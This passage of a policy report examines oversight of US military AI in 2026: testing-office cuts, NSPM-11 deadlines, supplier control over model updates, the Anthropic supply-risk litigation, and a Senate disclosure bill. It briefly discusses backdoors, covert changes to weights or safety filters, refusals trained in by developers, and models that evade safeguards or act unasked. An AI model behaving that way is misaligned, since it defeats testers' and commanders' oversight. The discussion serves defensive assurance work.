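The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare, which matters for AI because an enemy may combine jamming with deception. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapon projects were on their list in February 2026, and they worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some tests.

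In his order, Hegseth projected that the cuts would save $300 million a year and promised more lethal, ready and efficient forces. The cuts also fit his wider argument for speed, and GAO found they streamlined some processes. But the lawmakers who signed the August letter complained that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

GAO reported that the staff believe the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times points out that there is no confirmed case of this, but that is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one.

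Outsiders can also see less of the office's work, because its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, according to the lawmakers. GAO can publish its findings, but it can't make the Pentagon act on them. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons-testing policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The lawmakers wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

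### The office for responsible AI

DOT&E oversees weapons, but much military AI is not a weapon. A division of the Pentagon's AI office handles "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By then the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

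Three people could not review all of those uses, and doing so is not their job. The AI office provides guidance and policy, and the armed services and agencies carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises GAO's findings on this arrangement. Nine of the ten services and agencies GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. But the council that coordinates their work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete.

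The survey also suggests that the people who need evidence often don't get it. The Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, although officials had said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

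Even with ten people, the division would face a conflict between its duties. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. When a model fails its tests, the staff responsible for speeding up adoption have to argue for delaying it.

### What the White House ordered, and by when

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, set deadlines for some of what these offices lack. By September 3, officials were to produce:

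- a revised version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, with a fresh review every year
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements
- a plan for secure computing centres and an AI test range, if money is available.

By October 3, they were to produce:

- standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI for national security
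- a joint strategy that sets baseline security practices
- partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises.

No revised Directive 3000.09 appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after it was due. Officials may have met the other deadlines without the public knowing, because the White House told them to submit the test methods and security practices for review before publication, and some of the methods may be classified.

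The director of the National Security Agency helps lead the writing of the test methods. But the memorandum names no office to apply them, as Kane and Chaudhry complain, and it does not specify who can keep a model that fails the tests out of service. Good methods could therefore end up with too few people to use them, as happened with the responsible-AI division's tools.

Directive 3000.09 is stronger in this respect because it gives named officials the power to refuse. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, so it doesn't apply to Maven when Maven suggests a target and a person orders the strike.

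Where the directive draws this line determines which systems get a review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and recommends an update. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

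A defence secretary can rewrite the directive because it is department policy, not law. Senator Mark Kelly tried to partly fix this by adding a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If Congress enacts the provision, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, although the board can waive the department's own rules.

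### Updates and the supplier's control

The White House also treats the supplier as a possible cause of failure. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This is an assurance question because test results apply only to the version tested. The base with the cameras could check its model's fingerprint because it had the model file. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how agencies also buy AI as a service, in which the supplier provides the output on an ongoing basis. The buyer may then see only the answers. The supplier could change the model's weights, its safety filter or the standing instructions sent with every request, and any of these could make the old test results misleading.

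Users need updates, because a model that is never updated keeps its old weaknesses and may become less accurate as the world changes. They also need to know about each update before they rely on it.

Testing a model daily on questions with known answers can catch some unannounced changes. If a change makes 2% of the model's answers wrong, 50 randomly chosen questions have a 64% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 150 questions have a 95% chance. The test works best on tasks where the model normally gives the same answer each time.

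Updates are safer when delivering them and switching them on are separate steps. The supplier delivers a signed file, government testers compare the new version with the old one, and an official decides when to install it. If the model also runs on a network that only the government controls, the supplier cannot change it remotely.

A contract gives weaker protection. NSPM-11 allows agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means", but a clause only makes a secret change a breach of contract. The supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's network, may still be able to make the change.

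A supplier that needs government approval to switch off its model could wait days for it, even after discovering a backdoor. The contract should therefore name an official who can decide within hours.

A model may also refuse a task because its developer trained it to, without anyone interfering remotely. Testers can measure such refusals by giving the model a random sample of the unit's real tasks. If it refuses none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often it would refuse similar tasks.

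### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over how much say a supplier should have in the military's use of its AI reached the courts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security users but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from a later court opinion. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.

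The case for the Pentagon is that commanders need to know a tool will be available for any lawful mission. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic argued that the designation was retaliation for its refusal to remove safety limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company also argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

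The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so two courts heard the dispute. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The judge found that the designation in that case was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations, and was not based on a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*).

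On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. It also found that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under that law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

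The two rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws. They are harder to reconcile on retaliation because the California judge found that it occurred, while the Washington majority found no constitutional violation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

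Whoever wins the case, the Pentagon will still have to check what its suppliers can do. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit the language models that replaced it. Anthropic differed because it had openly objected to certain lawful uses, which could give a supplier a motive to interfere. Replacing the company removes that motive, but it doesn't show whether the new suppliers, or someone who breaks into their networks, could alter a model in service.

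### What the Senate bill would add

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require some AI suppliers to give the Pentagon details of their security measures, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. Vincent reported in October 2026 that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions.

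A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. It would also have to certify at least once every 90 days that its earlier disclosures were still accurate and complete.

These reports could give testers evidence that only the supplier has. If an intruder copied a model's weights, for example, testers could reopen any approval that assumed the enemy had no copy. But the seven days start only when the company discovers that a problem is "material", so a company that is slow to decide that a problem is material can report late without breaking the rule. The $100 million threshold could also exclude a small firm whose recogniser is critical to one mission.

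The bill had not become law as of October. If it did, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The Pentagon would also have to find the staff to read the reports and test the suppliers' claims.

GAO notes that the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI, which is another gap Congress must fill if it wants to know what it is overseeing. GAO's auditors had to choose their military examples from a classified list. They also found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in a contract, so one office can sign a weak contract after another has learned how to write a better one. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

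### British and NATO arrangements

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence makes named people responsible for a system's risks. JSP 936, its directive on AI, also requires each main part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. After the inquiry into the Nimrod crash, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate aviation safety. The regulator is separate from the commands that fly the aircraft and can act to stop unsafe flying, which is more power than DOT&E has. Its main concern is accidents, so it is better equipped to assess whether a drone will crash on its own than whether an enemy can mislead the drone's recogniser.

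AISI has the skills to test frontier models, as its cyber ranges show, but it is a civilian institute and cannot block a military purchase. The National Audit Office serves Parliament much as GAO serves Congress, and it too can report problems but cannot order the ministry to fix them.

NATO has less authority over its members' systems because each country approves its own. In 2022 the alliance set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, where national experts advise on responsible use and work on a certification standard. The board cannot stop a member from fielding a system that doesn't meet the standard.

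Military AI is harder to check when allies share it. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven for its operations command, so officers from many countries may rely on software whose test results belong to an American company or to another government. An ally that wants to judge the system for itself could require access to those results before letting its forces act on Maven's recommendations.
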